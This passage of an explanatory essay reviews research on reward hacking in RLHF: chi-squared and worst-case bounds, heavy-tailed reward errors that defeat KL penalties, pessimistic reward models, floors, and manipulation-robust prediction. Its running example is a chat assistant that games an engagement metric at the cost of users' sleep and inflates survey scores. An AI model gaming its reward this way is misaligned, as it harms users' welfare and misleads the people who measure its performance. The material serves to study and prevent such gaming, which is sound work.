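A company that knows the correlation between the metric and the index can use a different guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that people choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward for the behaviour they have in mind. They define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, and define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that yields a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

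Let x be a prompt and a reply together, and let μ(x) and μ_ref(x) be how often it occurs under the new and old policies. Rescale the metric and the index so that under the old policy each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call them m and i. Since both average zero under the old policy,

E_π[ m − r·i ] = Σ_x (m − r·i) · (μ − μ_ref)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Multiplying the first factor by √μ_ref and dividing the second by it gives

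E_π[ m − r·i ] ≤ √( Σ μ_ref · (m − r·i)² ) · √( Σ (μ − μ_ref)² / μ_ref )

The sum under the first root is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². The sum under the second is the chi-squared divergence, χ², another measure of how far the policy has moved. Rearranging,

E_π[ i ] ≥ (1/r) · ( E_π[ m ] − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Suppose the correlation is 0.95, and the new assistant writes only one kind of reply, which used to make up a tenth of all replies. Then χ² = 1/0.1 − 1 = 9, and the last term is √(0.0975 × 9), or about 0.94. The bound guarantees a gain in the index only if the metric has risen by more than 0.94 standard deviations. If the metric has risen by 1.5, the index has risen by at least 0.59, but if the metric has risen by 0.5, the index might have fallen by as much as 0.46.

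By the same inequality, the metric can rise by at most √χ², which is 3 standard deviations here. The policy therefore has to achieve at least 31% of the largest possible gain for the distance it has moved. With a correlation of 0.5, it would need at least 87%.

Because r is the correlation between the metric and the index, the guarantee covers the gap between them as well as estimation error. But r must be calculated across individual replies, and nobody observes the index for a single reply. Meta's correlation of 0.95 can't be used instead, because it concerned only hearts.

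Based on the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues tried maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They did this in five settings, three of them from Pan and co-authors' work on flawed rewards. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Setting | Old policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
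| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy did worse than the old policy in all five cases. The blood-glucose case shows why the choice of penalty matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes almost the same actions as the old one, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in actions would be small, whereas a penalty on differences in occupancy reflects the drift because occupancy includes the states the patient reaches. The two penalties are equivalent for single chat replies but would differ over a long conversation.

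The evidence for replacing KL with χ² in chat training is weaker. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27. The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, and the researchers found that a policy could exploit it too under enough optimization pressure. They also report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a company couldn't identify without observing the true reward.

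### Planning for the worst index

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask how bad the outcome could be if the company knows nothing about the index except its correlation with the metric. Any such index is r·m plus √(1 − r²) times something unrelated to m. If the metric has gained g, the unrelated part can have fallen by at most √(χ² − g²), so the worst possible change in the index is

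r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

They train the policy to maximize this. The break-even point is still about 0.94 for a correlation of 0.95 and a χ² of 9, but the new bound is tighter away from that point. For example, a gain of 1.5 in the metric now guarantees 0.61 instead of 0.59. The new bound is also the exact worst case, so a company that wants a stronger guarantee has to learn more about its index.

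A second version uses such knowledge by assuming that the index is a weighted sum of known components with unknown, nonnegative weights. It trains the policy for the worst weights consistent with the correlation. This suits a company that has decided to measure sleep and loneliness but not how to weight them. Training also shows under which weights the policy performs worst.

Both versions did better in the worst case than the earlier method, as expected, because they optimise for it. A more informative test drew 1,000 sets of weights at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The general version had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range. The version with known components lost some of its advantage when the true reward included components that the proxy lacked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and their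 search selected values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### When a KL penalty fails

Most developers of chat assistants use a KL penalty, which can fail completely if the reward has rare, enormous errors. A reward is heavy-tailed when its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the old policy, a new policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the old one. If the errors cause the heavy tail and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the old one.

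Suppose a new policy behaves like the old one, except that with probability 10/t it picks a reply whose error exceeds a threshold t. Its average reward then rises by about 10 or more. The table compares a heavy tail, where the old policy's chance of an error above x is 1/x³, with a light one, where that chance is e^(−x).

| Threshold | How often the policy picks such a reply | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL, light tail |
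|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10 million | 10.0 |

When the reward errors have a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with less and less KL divergence by exploiting rarer and larger errors. The χ² divergence rises as it does so, which means a χ² penalty would discourage this policy as long as the reward has finite variance.

Kwa and colleagues prove that gradually loosening a KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models and found the models' scores mostly consistent with light tails. The highest-scoring text they could find was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

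The assumption that error is independent of quality is the less plausible one. It fails if goodnights get more hearts than their quality merits and useful questions get fewer. Even if the error averages zero at every level of quality, choosing the highest-scoring replies can fail when errors are larger for mediocre replies, because the top scores then go to mediocre replies that were overrated by chance. Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and co-authors saw quality fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

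A developer can rule out heavy tails by using a bounded reward, and a predicted probability of a heart is already bounded. But where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, capping the reward removes the system's incentive to seek the largest gains and avoid the largest losses.

Another approach is to make the reward pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhu et al., 2025) trains a reward model against a policy that picks its highest-scoring replies. The reward model learns to score those replies lower while still fitting its training data. This should lower the score of the page of emojis, which hardly appears in the data. It wouldn't lower the score of the warm goodnight much, because thousands of real hearts support it.

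### Rewarding more of the index

None of these methods changes what the reward measures. A developer can also add measures of what it omits, usually in a weighted sum like Meta's mixture of helpfulness, safety and hearts. But in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one component can offset any loss in another.

Floors prevent the worst of this damage. In the fixed-budget example, officials who maximised 0.5y + 0.3h + 0.2e gave education nothing, and the index fell to zero. With floors of 0.3 on health and education, they would allocate 0.9 to income and the index would be 0.433. Floors of 0.45 would raise it to 0.495, close to the peak of 0.500, but floors of 0.8 would together exceed the whole budget. A floor doesn't reward officials for exceeding it, so they will usually provide exactly the minimum.

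In 2023, Moskovitz and co-authors proposed capping each component reward at its proxy point, the level beyond which they assume raising it no longer improves the real outcome. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one learned reward. Developers train policies on the reward with no KL penalty, plot the reward against a gold score, and note the reward at which the gold score starts to fall. They repeat this several times and keep the most cautious value. In the final training run, they look for the policy that reaches this value while staying closest to the old policy.

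With several components, one can write the objective as

−D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ_k λ_k · ( E[ r_k ] − c_k )

where r_k is a component reward and c_k its proxy point. Training raises the weight λ_k while the component is below its point and lowers it once the component is above. Nobody has to fix the weights in advance, as Meta did.

However, proxy points can move when the budget changes. With a budget of 1.5, the index peaks when income reaches 0.5, but with a budget of 2.4 it peaks at 0.8. A developer who measured the point under one budget would stop too soon or too late under another. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. That seems largely right, because the gold score used to locate each proxy point already depends on someone's judgement about how much each component matters. Floors still have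 one practical advantage, which is that people who disagree about weights may agree on a minimum nobody should fall below.

*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds a reward from measurable features of a reply, such as length, repetition and relevance to the question, and tests repeatedly during training whether that reward and a gold model's score keep rising together. When they don't, a developer can see which feature to change. Lambert warns, though, that making a reward more specific carries a strong risk of making training unstable.

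### Would the full index solve the problem?

If the chat company drops hearts and trains a reward model on its survey scores instead, it removes the gap between the metric and the index, so an assistant can no longer gain by trading sleep for hearts. Estimation error and the mismatch between the index and welfare remain.

The estimation error will probably grow, because each survey answer follows perhaps several hundred replies and the company has to work out which replies affected the answer. With so few answers to learn from, a reward model may give high scores to replies that happened to go to people who were already content.

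The indicators also become targets for optimisation. If a survey asks users how well they sleep, an assistant could raise the reported scores without anyone sleeping better, for example by encouraging people to describe their week cheerfully. A ministry rewarded for years of schooling can keep children in classrooms where they learn nothing.

Rewarding the full index moves the problem to its indicators, which can also be inflated. Doing so is still worthwhile if the indicators are harder to inflate than the old metric, and sleep measured by a wearable device is harder to inflate than a count of hearts. The company also needs to keep some measure of welfare out of the reward, because a survey no longer provides an independent check once the assistant has learned to raise its scores.

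### Anticipating gaming

Researchers can measure how easily someone can inflate an indicator. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did so for phone use in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Lenders in developing countries use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers learn which habits raise their borrowing limit. Lenders commonly respond by keeping the rule secret and retraining it. In simulations, repeated retraining sometimes converged slowly or not at all.

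The researchers' method takes people's reactions into account from the start. Suppose a rule gives β points per text message, and sending s extra messages is as bad for a person as losing ½cs² points. The person does best by sending β/c extra messages, which adds β²/c to their score. If everyone had the same c, all scores would rise equally and the ranking would not change. The harm comes from differences in c. With β = 2, someone with c = 1 gains 4 points and someone with c = 4 gains 1, so two people with equal incomes end up 3 points apart. Halving β cuts this difference to 0.75.

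The method chooses the weights that will predict best after people have reacted to them. It is somewhat less accurate on the original data, and relies less on behaviour that people can easily change.

To test it, the researchers recruited 1,557 people in Kenya and gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones. They first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, to learn how hard each one was to change. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. The average length of calls was easier to change than the variation in their length.

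They then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they had, for instance, a high income, and told some of them how the rule worked. Disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the new ones. This is strong evidence that the method helps, since real people had money at stake and chance decided who saw the rule. (By 2026 the researchers had retitled the work *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a more modest claim.)

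The method assumes that changing a behaviour doesn't change the outcome itself, so it doesn't cover a pupil who studies harder to pass a test. It also needs correct outcome data for a sample of people. If the data are medical costs when the aim is to find sick patients, the rule will be hard to game but will still predict the wrong thing.

In the chat company's case, the assistant being trained is what games the proxy. The company could borrow the first half of the experiment by briefly rewarding the assistant for one feature at a time and measuring how much each feature changes. An assistant can easily write "bye", so the reward model should give it little weight. But some features that are easy to produce may also help people, and the company would need its survey to identify them.

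### The methods compared

| Method | What it requires | Guarantee | Effect on the inherited metric-index gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Karwowski and colleagues) | An upper limit on the angle between metric and index | The index doesn't fall during training, if the limit is right | Leaves the gap, but stops before the policy can exploit it |
| χ² penalty (Laidlaw and colleagues) | The correlation between metric and index under the old policy | A minimum change in the index, which may be negative | Leaves the gap, but limits the harm |
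| Worst-case training (Liu and colleagues) | The same correlation, and optionally a list of components | The exact worst case for that correlation | Leaves the gap, but limits the harm more tightly |
| KL penalty (Kwa and colleagues) | Light-tailed error that is independent of the index | Rising quality if both hold; none with heavy-tailed error | Leaves the gap, which usually breaks the independence assumption |
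| Pessimistic reward model | Data on the metric only | None for the index | None, because the data support the inflated scores |
| Floors and proxy points | A limit for each component, and a gold score to find proxy points | Components stay within their limits, as far as anyone can measure them | Narrows the gap for the components included |
| Full index as the reward | Enough index data to train on | None | Removes the gap, but leaves the one between index and welfare |
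| Anticipating gaming (Björkegren and colleagues) | The cost of changing each behaviour, and true outcomes for a sample | Stable predictions, if the costs are right | Reduces the part due to gaming, but keeps any gap in the training labels |
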